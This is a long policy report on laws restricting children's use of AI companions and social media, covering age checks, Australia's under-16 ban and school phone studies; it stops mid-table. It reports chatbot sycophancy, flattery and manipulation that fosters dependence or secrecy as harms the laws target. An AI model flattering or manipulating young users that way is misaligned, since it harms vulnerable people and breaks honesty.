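Legislators who want special rules for children have to decide what the rules restrict as well as choose an age. Suppose that a fifteen-year-old talks to an AI companion every evening. A law could affect her in five ways:

1. A ban below a certain age keeps her off the product altogether.
2. A feature restriction lets her use the product but forbids it to do certain things with minors, such as play her boyfriend.
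3. A parental consent rule leaves the decision to her mother or father.
4. Safer defaults start her off with, for example, no notifications and a time limit, which someone can later change.
5. A duty to assess and audit risk makes the company look for dangers to children and lets an outsider check its work. She may never notice it.

Many laws combine several of these. The table lists each law under the kind of rule it illustrates best.

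| Kind of rule | Law or proposal | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | California's four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys | Under 16 | Signed September 2026 |
| Ban | UK social media ban | Under 16 | Planned for spring 2027 |
| Ban | US GUARD Act, on AI companions | Under 18 | Proposed |
| Feature restriction | New York S9051B, on chatbots | Under 18 | Signed; in force 1 January 2027 |
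| Feature restriction | California AB 1709, on social media | Under 16 | Signed; due in force January 2027, challenged in court |
| Parental consent | Ohio's social media law | Under 16 | Restored by an appeals court in June 2026 |
| Safer defaults | Virginia's one-hour daily limit on social media | Under 16 | Blocked by a judge in February 2026 |
| Assessment and audit | California SB 1119, on companion chatbots | Under 18 | Signed; duties start 1 July 2027 |

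### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). His organisation helped to develop it, so he is not a neutral judge.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies to much more than companion apps. Its rules for "AI companions" cover any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This includes ChatGPT, Claude and AI tutors. An earlier draft called such systems "advanced chatbots". In June, CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that the definition included tutors, language apps and research tools. Legislators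 changed the name to "covered AI companion" but kept almost the same definition.

A company may not give a minor a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal;
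4. flatters the user or is sycophantic;
5. brings up the user's emotions without being asked;
6. uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago;
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the state's attorney general identifies in regulations;
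9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourages the user to keep their conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid professional or adult help;
11. puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety rules;
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

The list mixes things hardly anyone would defend with things people do in any friendly conversation. The final version forbids flattery outright, whereas the draft that CCIA criticised forbade it only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety.

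The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but a company may offer the forbidden features only after an acceptable age check has shown that the user is not a minor. The law firm Fox Rothschild therefore reads the law as requiring age checks, despite the words "actual knowledge". Adults who refuse the check will get the children's version. Companies must offer more than one method of checking, including one that doesn't depend on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must also delete the data afterwards, with narrow exceptions.

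Three kinds of system are exempt: chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, chatbots that it offers solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", and systems that businesses use internally. The first two are exempt only if they cannot respond on any other topic.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to pay damages or destroy data and the algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't define a violation, so a company's total penalty is hard to predict. Suppose minors in New York receive a million replies a day from one chatbot, and one in a thousand is flattering. If each flattering reply is a violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million a day.

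Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that no developer can promise a chatbot that never flatters users, though attorneys general are unlikely to ask for one.

### A homework helper that remembers

A made-up case shows how the law might work. A sixteen-year-old who uses an AI helper for chemistry tells it on Monday that her parents are separating and that she is terrified of Friday's test. On Wednesday the helper starts with an easy question and explains that it did so because she was worried.

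That reply would break the law because her fear of the test is information about her well-being that she mentioned in an earlier session. If the helper also asked how things were at home, it would be bringing up her emotions unprompted. Calling itself her tutor might imply a professional relationship.

An AI tutor could probably remember that a pupil confuses moles with grams. The law's memory rule covers health, well-being and "matters personal to the user", and a mistake in chemistry doesn't naturally belong there, though the law leaves "personal" undefined. The restrictions would eliminate tutoring that adapts to a pupil's mood, but CCIA goes too far when it says they would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil.

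The exemption for research and technical assistance is unlikely to cover a helper that can talk about a divorce, because the law doesn't mention teaching and such a helper is not "unable to respond" on other topics. Its developer could qualify more easily by limiting it to chemistry, but then it couldn't respond properly if a child wrote that she wanted to die. The exemption therefore means that chatbots that can't help a child in distress are regulated the least.

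The memory rule exists because a companion can use what it has stored about a lonely girl's fears to keep her talking. But the rule makes no exception for safety, so when she sounds hopeless today, a chatbot may not be allowed to consider the suicidal thoughts she mentioned last week.

The law comes close to banning companion apps for minors. A Replika with no feelings, opinions, relationship or memory of the user's life is no longer a companion, and its maker has little reason to offer it to minors. For general-purpose chatbots, the law formally restricts only some features. Pupils can still ask for help with an essay, and companies can build a plainer version for them. Whether companies will do so depends on how they judge the legal risk, and some may find it cheaper to exclude everyone in New York who hasn't proved that they are an adult.

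The bill's supporters have not always stressed the difference. When the bill left its first committee in January or February 2026, a New York State Senate release titled *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* described it as keeping chatbots from minors "when the technology contains certain unsafe features". The attorney general can settle much of this through regulations that define what counts as flattery, a personal matter or a violation.

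### California's turn to audits

California's SB 243, which regulates AI companions, was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They have further duties towards users they know to be minors. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators replaced the bill's requirement for outside audits with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew their support.

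New York already had a similar law. Since November 2025 it has required AI companion companies to refer users at risk of suicide to a crisis service and to remind users every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, WSHU (2025) reported. Such laws require safety procedures but don't regulate the companion's personality.

California brought back independent audits in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. It must also submit to independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury (CalMatters, 2026).

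The law also requires safer default settings and restricts some features. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists time limits, no notifications and limited long-term memory as settings that only a parent can change. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive praise, and manipulation that fosters reliance or isolation. They must tell a parent about a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

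The parents of the girl with the chemistry test could let the helper remember her worries in California, but not in New York. California's law also requires reasonable measures, so a company that tests carefully has a defence when its chatbot is occasionally too effusive. But a warning about self-harm could go to a parent the girl is afraid of.

The audits have weaknesses too. The attorney general can obtain a report only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents can't use the reports to compare products. And an audit that checks only single replies would miss emotional dependence.

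Unlike in New York, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. They would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

### Social media rules for under-16s

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, under which social media companies must either remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or keep those users off the platform. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked him to veto the bill, arguing that it defines these features so broadly that it amounts to a full ban, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

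The privacy group EPIC disagrees. It opposes flat bans but considers AB 1709 more likely than a ban to protect children and survive in court, because the law targets design. Which group is right depends largely on what companies do. If Instagram offers fifteen-year-olds a feed that ends, the law only restricts a feature, but if Instagram finds such a feed unprofitable and closes their accounts, the law is in effect a ban for them, as New York's chatbot law might be.

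A lawsuit can also change a product's design. CalMatters reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion to settle a case brought by a coalition of states, to limit "likes" on minors' accounts, and to stop sending minors notifications during school hours.

The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would ban under-16s from social media, following the model of Australia's ban on accounts. According to its *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, it plans to cover services like Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X, but not WhatsApp, Signal or dedicated educational platforms. Ministers promised to put the first regulations before Parliament by the end of the year, and expect the changes to take effect in spring 2027.

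The plan uses different ages for different services and features. It would restrict livestreaming and contact from strangers for under-16s on other services too, including games. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds could use social media, but with livestreaming and contact from strangers switched off by default. The plan treats chatbots separately and sets a different age limit for romantic chatbots than for social media. This makes sense if the harms differ, since a girl may be ready to manage a group chat before she is ready for a chatbot that acts as her boyfriend and never argues with her.

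The government says that nine in ten parents in its consultation backed a ban, and that two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. People with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation, so these figures probably overstate support. Young people who would restrict "at least some" platforms also may not support restricting every platform on this list.

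### Proposals in Congress and rules elsewhere

The US Congress has considered several approaches but has not settled on one. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and make companies check all users' ages. The bill defines a companion by what its maker designed it to do, such as simulate friendship or therapy. This definition is narrower than New York's, but people could still dispute whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot that many teenagers treat as a friend.

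In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced a milder package of children's bills. One of them, the SAFE Bots Act, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, give them crisis contacts and suggest a break after three hours. It would also override state laws on the same subjects. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors. The CHATBOT Act, which Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in the Senate in April 2026, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications.

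Whether these bills override state laws may matter more to children in New York and California than anything else in them. A weak federal law that replaced state laws would leave those children less protected than if Congress did nothing.

The European Parliament voted 483 to 92 in November 2025 for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions across the EU. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent. The vote was a request, because Parliament can't propose EU legislation itself.

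Australia regulates companions separately from its account ban. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require services, including companion chatbots, to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating from under-18s. Because the codes focus on content, a companion that tells a fourteen-year-old every night how much it missed her would not obviously break them, although that is the behaviour most likely to make her dependent.

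China's internet regulator, by contrast, addressed the relationship itself in its December 2025 draft rules on "human-like" AI. The draft would bar providers from designing a service to replace social contact or induce addiction. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship, and a special mode would limit their time. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatens suicide, and security assessments of large services. It included something close to all five kinds of rule. But providers have to detect emotional dependence before they can act on it, so the rules also imply that companies answerable to the Chinese state would closely monitor private conversations.

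### Free speech in the American courts

US laws that limit what minors can see or say online usually face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Minors have free-speech rights too, and companies argue that choosing what to show people is speech. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025, but most of what teenagers read online is legal for them.

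Lower courts have disagreed about social media laws. Virginia's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, limited under-16s to an hour a day unless a parent changed the setting. On 27 February, a federal judge blocked enforcement because NetChoice, a trade group that represents companies such as Meta and TikTok, was likely to win its case against the law (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*).

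In June, ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reported that an appeals court had restored Ohio's law requiring parental consent for users under 16. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis argue that the court relied on frightening anecdotes and ignored evidence that social media's effects on children are mixed. Later that month, a judge in Nebraska blocked a similar consent rule and its age checks but kept a requirement for a dashboard that lets parents monitor their child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

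California had more success with a law about design. In August a federal judge refused to block SB 976, an earlier law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Meta, Google and TikTok challenged AB 1709 in November with mostly the same arguments, according to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. EPIC had filed a brief supporting SB 976 in the August case, so it has a stake in that description.

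The Virginia, Nebraska and SB 976 rulings came early in the cases, when a judge only estimates who will win. Virginia's adjustable limit failed while Ohio's stricter consent rule survived, so the rulings don't show that a milder rule is always safer in court.

Laws on chatbots raise a harder free-speech question than laws on feeds. A feed mostly arranges posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot generates new sentences. New York's law forbids some of those sentences because of what they express, such as an opinion or a compliment, which looks more like a restriction on speech than a ban on infinite scroll does. However, a program has no opinions to express, and the judge in the Garcia case was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A company could reply that users have a right to receive the words regardless of their source. The rules against deception and sexual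 material would probably be easier to defend than the rule against opinions.

### Overbreadth and useful tools

A law is overbroad if it forbids much more than the harm it is meant to prevent. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft of the bill covered homework tools, reading aids and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of a companion.

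Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other tragedies show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies. Ambrose advises against bans for minors, age checks for all users, time limits and "scapegoating" sycophancy, and recommends parental controls, rules for conversations about suicide, more research and a "child flag". A parent would set this flag once on a phone or computer, and apps would have to check for it.

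ITIF's child flag is a good idea because most adults would never have to prove their age. California's law uses something similar, an age-bracket signal that an operating system or app store passes to the chatbot. But ITIF's flag is optional, so it protects only children whose parents turn it on. Parental controls have the same limitation, and many parents don't know their teenager uses chatbots.

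The advice to leave sycophancy alone is weaker, because sycophancy is among the best-supported harms of chatbots, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed. New York's law doesn't define flattery, which is a reasonable objection to the law but not a sufficient reason for legislators to leave sycophancy alone.

CCIA proposes to protect only children under 13, the age used in the federal law on children's data. It points out that a sixteen-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a seven-year-old. This is a fair argument for more than one age limit. But a limit of 13 would not have covered Sewell Setzer, who was 14, or Adam Raine, who was 16. Teenagers that age are also much more likely than small children to look for a romantic companion.

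The sponsors have mostly replied by citing deaths. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's and could no longer tell parents they were not taking their children's safety seriously. Hochul gave a similar reason when she signed the bill. Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to forbid chatbots to encourage suicide or secrecy, but it doesn't explain why they should also be forbidden to give an opinion about a poem.

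California's sponsors have a better answer to the charge that their law is too broad. Buffy Wicks, one of the three, said they had negotiated for months with the people affected, and OpenAI supported the result, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". But a large company's support doesn't prove that a law is well designed, because large companies can afford audits more easily than their smaller rivals can. According to the California State Assembly, a group representing start-ups complained that start-ups would bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

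CCIA also warns that strict rules could push teenagers towards foreign or underground companions with no safeguards, but it offers no evidence of how many would switch. The risk is probably greatest for teenagers who are already attached to a companion, since they would lose something they care about on the day the law took effect. New York's law makes no provision for them. A company that has to remove a character's affection overnight could at least warn users beforehand and give them the name of someone to talk to.

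## How age checks work and what happened in Australia

An age limit works only if a company can tell who is under it. For years, most companies just asked users their age. eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator, questioned eight services, including YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, and found that many asked new users only for a date of birth, so a child under 13 could join by entering a false year. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a date of birth to stricter checks. Companies can check a document, estimate age from a face, infer it from behaviour or rely on the user's phone or app store. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025, is the largest test of these methods so far.

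### Checking documents

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie, which a program compares with the photo on the document. Without the selfie, a child can pass the check with a parent's licence. A genuine document gives an exact date of birth, which no other method does.

The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Whoever runs the check receives a name, a face and a document number, and can often link them to an account. For a companion app, that could tie a person's legal identity to their most private conversations. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through an outside firm that handled customer support, including appeals about age. A specialist company can check the document and tell the platform only whether the user is over 16, but hackers may then attack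 the specialist.

Document checks also exclude people who have no documents. Many sixteen-year-olds don't drive, and some have never had a passport. Australian law therefore forbids platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation doesn't require users to give their names. A program trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a user's age from a selfie. The company can delete the selfie straight away, but users have to trust that it does.

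The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such programs in 2024. On a large set of visa photographs, the best one was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks to platforms, has reported an average error of about 1.3 years for people aged 13 to 17. Yoti was testing its own product, which may have biased the result, but its figure could also be lower because teenagers' ages are easier to guess than those of adults, who made up most of NIST's test.

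Before the ban, the Australian government commissioned a trial of age checks from dozens of suppliers. The trial concluded that age assurance was feasible, but that estimates based on faces were unreliable for people within two or three years of the age limit. These estimates were also less accurate for people who weren't white. A dark-skinned 17-year-old girl is therefore more likely than a white boy of the same age to have to show ID.

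Some children also cheat by using make-up or an older sibling's face. In 2025, British users got past Discord's check by showing it a character from a video game.

### Where to set the pass mark

The following illustration shows why a limit of 16 is so hard to enforce with faces alone. It assumes that estimates scatter around a person's true age $a$ in a bell curve with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of two years. If the pass mark is $T$, the chance of passing is

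$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{T - a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| True age | Chance of passing a mark of 16 | Chance of passing a mark of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7% | 1% |
| 15.5 | 40% | 11% |
| 17.5 | 77% | 40% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |

With the threshold at 16, two in five children aged 15.5 pass the check. Raising it to 18 cuts that to about one in nine, but the check then stops 60% of people aged 17.5, who are old enough for the service and would need some other proof of age, such as a document.

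A standard deviation of two years corresponds to an average error of about 1.6 years, slightly worse than Yoti's figure for teenagers and much better than NIST's for visa photographs. With Yoti's error, the child of 15.5 would still pass a mark of 16 about 38% of the time, and with NIST's, about 45%. More accurate software therefore makes little difference for children close to the limit, but it matters more when the pass mark is set above the limit. At a mark of 18, the same child would pass 6% of the time with Yoti's error and 26% with NIST's.

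Real checks may do worse than this because a child can often try again. Three independent attempts would raise an 11% chance of passing to almost 30%. Attempts by the same child are not fully independent, though, because a boy who looks 14 in one selfie will probably look 14 in the next.

### Inferring age from behaviour

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The prediction is based on how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they gave. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its settings for under-18s, which an adult can remove by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. It checks ages with its own model and outside tools, including Persona's.

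Most adults never have to do anything under this system, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the children. A new account has little history to judge, and a teacher who spends every evening on homework questions may look like a pupil.

Neither company gave an error rate when it announced its system. Even a low error rate would affect many people. For example, if a hypothetical chatbot had 800 million users, a tenth of them minors, and its model classified 95% of each group correctly, the model would treat 4 million minors as adults and 36 million adults as minors. About a third of the people in the restricted version would be adults.

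### Checks by the phone or app store

A phone or app store can also establish a user's age once and pass it on to every app. California's age-bracket signal will work this way from January 2027. Whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system tells apps only whether the person is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. A small companion app therefore never has to handle passports or face scans.

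The signal is only as accurate as the information someone entered during set-up. If a boy gets his mother's old phone and it is still signed in to her account, every app on it treats him as an adult. The method also works poorly on shared tablets and library computers. It doesn't exclude people without identity documents, but it gives Apple and Google more control over what other developers can offer.

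### What Australia's law requires

The Australian law covers accounts on ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Threads, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, and parents can't consent to an exception. Children and parents face no penalty. The law doesn't cover messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox, and children may still view anything a platform shows without a login.

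Companies closed more than 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, by the government's count. According to 柳 (2026), in the Chinese news report *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？*, Meta alone had closed 1.536 million on Facebook and Instagram by 30 November 2026, more than twice its total at the end of June. These figures don't show how many children left, because one child may have several accounts and can open another.

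### The first three months

The regulator began its own evaluation by surveying 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and a parent of each, shortly before the ban. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), published in July, reports results for 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered again in March and April. Among them, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

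The second pair of figures understates the ban's effect because it includes children who watched YouTube without logging in, which the law allows. Still, only 3% of the whole group had gone from having an account to not using the platforms at all. About 13% had lost or closed all their accounts, but most of those children kept using the platforms without one.

Children who still had accounts could give more than one reason. Half said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. Most hadn't needed a clever workaround, so the survey is better evidence of how rarely companies checked ages than of how well the checks worked.

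The evaluation had no comparison group, so it can't separate the ban's effect from seasonal changes. It also relied on what children were willing to report. eSafety has an interest in blaming the companies it regulates, although outside academics reviewed the report and independent studies also found few effective checks.

The regulator had earlier reported better results. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) cites a drop in account ownership from 49.7% to 31.3%. That figure appears to come from parents, whose reports are unreliable. In the later survey, a third of the parents whose children had recently used social media didn't know it, up from just under a quarter before the ban. Some children may have started hiding their use, which would make it harder for them to ask for help if something went wrong.

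*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), in the *British Medical Journal*, followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16. It compared those just below the age limit with those just above it, before the ban and three months after. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference at 16 would suggest that the law had an effect. The study found no clear evidence that the ban affected daily use of social media or time spent on it. More than 85% of under-16s were still on restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts, and although two-thirds had met an age check, they usually only had to state their age, according to Switzer.

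This design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but 408 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. It could also understate the effect. If 16-year-olds used Snapchat less because their younger friends had left, use would fall on both sides of the age limit and the gap would shrink. And we can learn little about twelve-year-olds from people close to the limit, because face checks can more easily identify twelve-year-olds as underage.

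### Later results

By the middle of the year the ban seemed to be getting weaker. In March and April, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18. They found that 63.8% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27% of likely users were staying away:

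$$1 - \frac{63.8}{87.1} \approx 0.27.$$

This estimate is probably too generous, because use rises with age. A comparison with only the sixteen-year-olds, 81% of whom used the platforms, gives about 21%. However, the researchers count teenagers as compliant only if they stayed off the platforms altogether, which is more than the law requires.

柳 reports that the figure had fallen to 6% when the same team asked again in the middle of the year. A separate study in *JAMA Pediatrics* compared 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July 2026 with a group surveyed in February 2024 and found similar daily use. In the 2026 group, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). The sample is small, and the ban could still have had an effect if use would otherwise have risen in the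 more than two years between surveys.

Bursztyn and colleagues had predicted the decline. They asked teenagers what share of their peers would have to stay off the banned platforms before they would stay off too. Teenagers under the ban answered 68% on average, but believed only 30% were staying off. If $F(c)$ is the share of teenagers who are content to stay off when a share $c$ of their peers do, compliance is stable only where $F(c) = c$. When compliance is above that level, some of those who left feel too isolated and return, which makes leaving less attractive to the rest.

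The researchers put the stable point at about 15%. They were right about the direction but too optimistic about the level. People often misjudge what they would do in a situation they haven't experienced, and these teenagers had never seen two-thirds of their classmates leave. Bursztyn also owns part of a company that makes digital wellness tools and could benefit if governments look for alternatives to bans.

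### Whether the ban has failed

If the purpose was to get most under-16s off social media within a year, the ban has failed. It has also treated children unevenly. 柳 describes Oscar, a boy in Sydney who lost the YouTube channel where he showed how he caught and cooked fish, and gave up the hobby. Henry, a few weeks short of 13, was recently able to open a Facebook account.

The government likens the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Drinking ages have reduced road deaths even though many teenagers drink under age. A law can also help parents say no and gradually change what children see as normal.

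There are early signs of such a change in the eSafety survey. The share of children who said most people their age used social media fell from 85% to 74%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43% to 36%. Fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

However, drinking ages work partly because a shop assistant can refuse to sell a bottle, and half of the children who kept their accounts had faced no comparable barrier. The comparison with smoking is not encouraging either. When well-connected people in Britain and the United States gave up cigarettes in the 1980s and 1990s, those who still smoked moved to the edge of their social circles. In Australia, teenagers see those who obey the ban as less popular, and a member of Bursztyn's team, quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Social media*, says the dynamic seen with smoking is "currently nowhere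 to be seen". But the change in smoking came decades after the first warning labels, so a single year can't refute the government's view.

A ban that companies haven't carried out is different from a ban that doesn't work. Louise Holly of the University of Geneva argues that the law was meant to change what platforms do, not children's habits, and that the failure lies with the platforms (Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026)). The evidence from the first three months supports her, but it can't show whether proper age checks would have worked, because most children never had to go through one.

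Australia is now trying to force companies to check users' ages. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*). On 9 December the responsible minister, Anika Wells, was still warning of court action (BriefTea, *Only 6% stayed off social media under Australia under-16 ban*). Reddit and a campaign group, the Digital Freedom Project, are also challenging the law itself. The High Court began hearing their cases in November, and Reddit argues that the law restricts political expression (EconoTimes, 2026, *Australia’s High Court Hears Challenges to Under-16 Social Media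 Law*).

If the companies start checking everyone and use still doesn't fall, the case against the ban will be much stronger. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest alternatives, including caps on time and limits by school year instead of birthday. A limit by school year would at least put classmates under the same rule.

### What Australia's experience means for companions

A regulator would have to pursue far more companies to keep children away from AI companions than to keep them off social media. Australia could concentrate on ten platforms because a social network is of little use to a child until their friends join. An AI companion doesn't need other users to be useful, and a small team can build one on a rented language model and host it abroad. Anyone with a good enough computer can also download an open model and run it at home, where no company can check their age. App stores could block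 children from many small companion apps, but not from websites or models that run on a child's own computer.

Yet the social pressure that undermined the Australian ban would be much weaker for AI companions, because a child can give one up without waiting for two-thirds of their friends to do the same. They can also look for a replacement without persuading anyone else to switch.

Some Australian children tried other services. Between the two eSafety surveys, the share using Pinterest rose from 17% to 22%, and daily use of messaging rose from 41% to 52%. Use of AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly. This is only mildly reassuring about whether a social media ban would drive children to chatbots, because most of the children hadn't left social media and so had little to replace.

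Few children used a VPN, which suggests that many do whatever is easiest. If the largest chatbots checked every user's age properly, they might stop most casual underage use, though the most attached teenagers could still switch to unregulated companions.

Companies could also accept stricter checks if these controlled only some features. Australia's platforms had a reason to set a low pass mark, because they lost a customer whenever they wrongly took away a sixteen-year-old's account. A chatbot company could set the mark well above the legal age and give anyone who failed a version without romance or flattery. In the illustration, a mark of 18 would wrongly give 60% of people aged 17.5 that version, but they could still use the rest of the chatbot.

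## Phones and AI in middle and secondary schools

In Australia, many teenagers stayed on social media because their friends did and because few platforms properly checked their ages. Schools are better placed to deal with both problems because they know each pupil's age, can apply the same rule to a whole class, and have teachers who can see a phone on a desk. They can also teach pupils how the products work. But a school controls only one place for part of the day. A pupil who sleeps for eight hours and spends six and a half at school is awake elsewhere for another nine and a half.

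### The options

Schools restrict phones at different times and in different ways. A lesson-time ban lets pupils use their phones at break and lunch, while a "bell-to-bell" ban covers the whole school day. Pupils may keep their phones switched off in their bags, hand them in, or seal them in a fabric pouch with a magnetic lock, which they carry until staff let them open it.

For AI there are roughly four options:

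- **Blocked:** the school bars chatbots from its network and devices.
- **Supervised:** pupils use a chatbot for a set task while a teacher watches or can read the exchanges.
- **Licensed:** the school pays for a version with its own filters, records and limits.
- **Open:** pupils may use any chatbot, subject to rules about honesty.

Pupils can use AI on their phones at home even if their school blocks it, so the school still has to decide what homework is for.

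### Five studies of phone bans

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools. Twenty schools banned recreational phone use during the school day and ten allowed it at least some of the time. Because the study compared pupils at one point in time, other differences between the schools could hide an effect of the phone policies or look like one.

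*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) studies a large Florida district that began requiring pupils to keep their phones silenced and in their bags all day in 2023. Because every school had the ban, the researchers compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them less. They estimated pupils' use by comparing phone signals on ordinary school days with signals on days when only teachers came in.

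Two studies examined lockable phone pouches in schools across the United States. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) used each school's average results. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.3 million individual pupils at 4,600 schools. Both compared changes at schools that adopted pouches with changes at similar schools that didn't.

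The only randomised trial of the five took place in Indian colleges. Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen (2025) studied nearly 17,000 students at ten institutions and randomly chose which cohorts had to hand in their phones, according to Wharton Magazine.

The table gives each study's main results, with a dash for any outcome not among them. SD stands for standard deviation. A gain of 0.01 SD would move a middle-ranked pupil up by about 0.4 percentile points.

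| Study | Scores or grades | Discipline and behaviour | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues | No clear difference | No clear difference in disruption | No clear difference |
| Figlio and Özek | +1.1 percentiles by the second spring | Suspensions up 12% in the first year | – |
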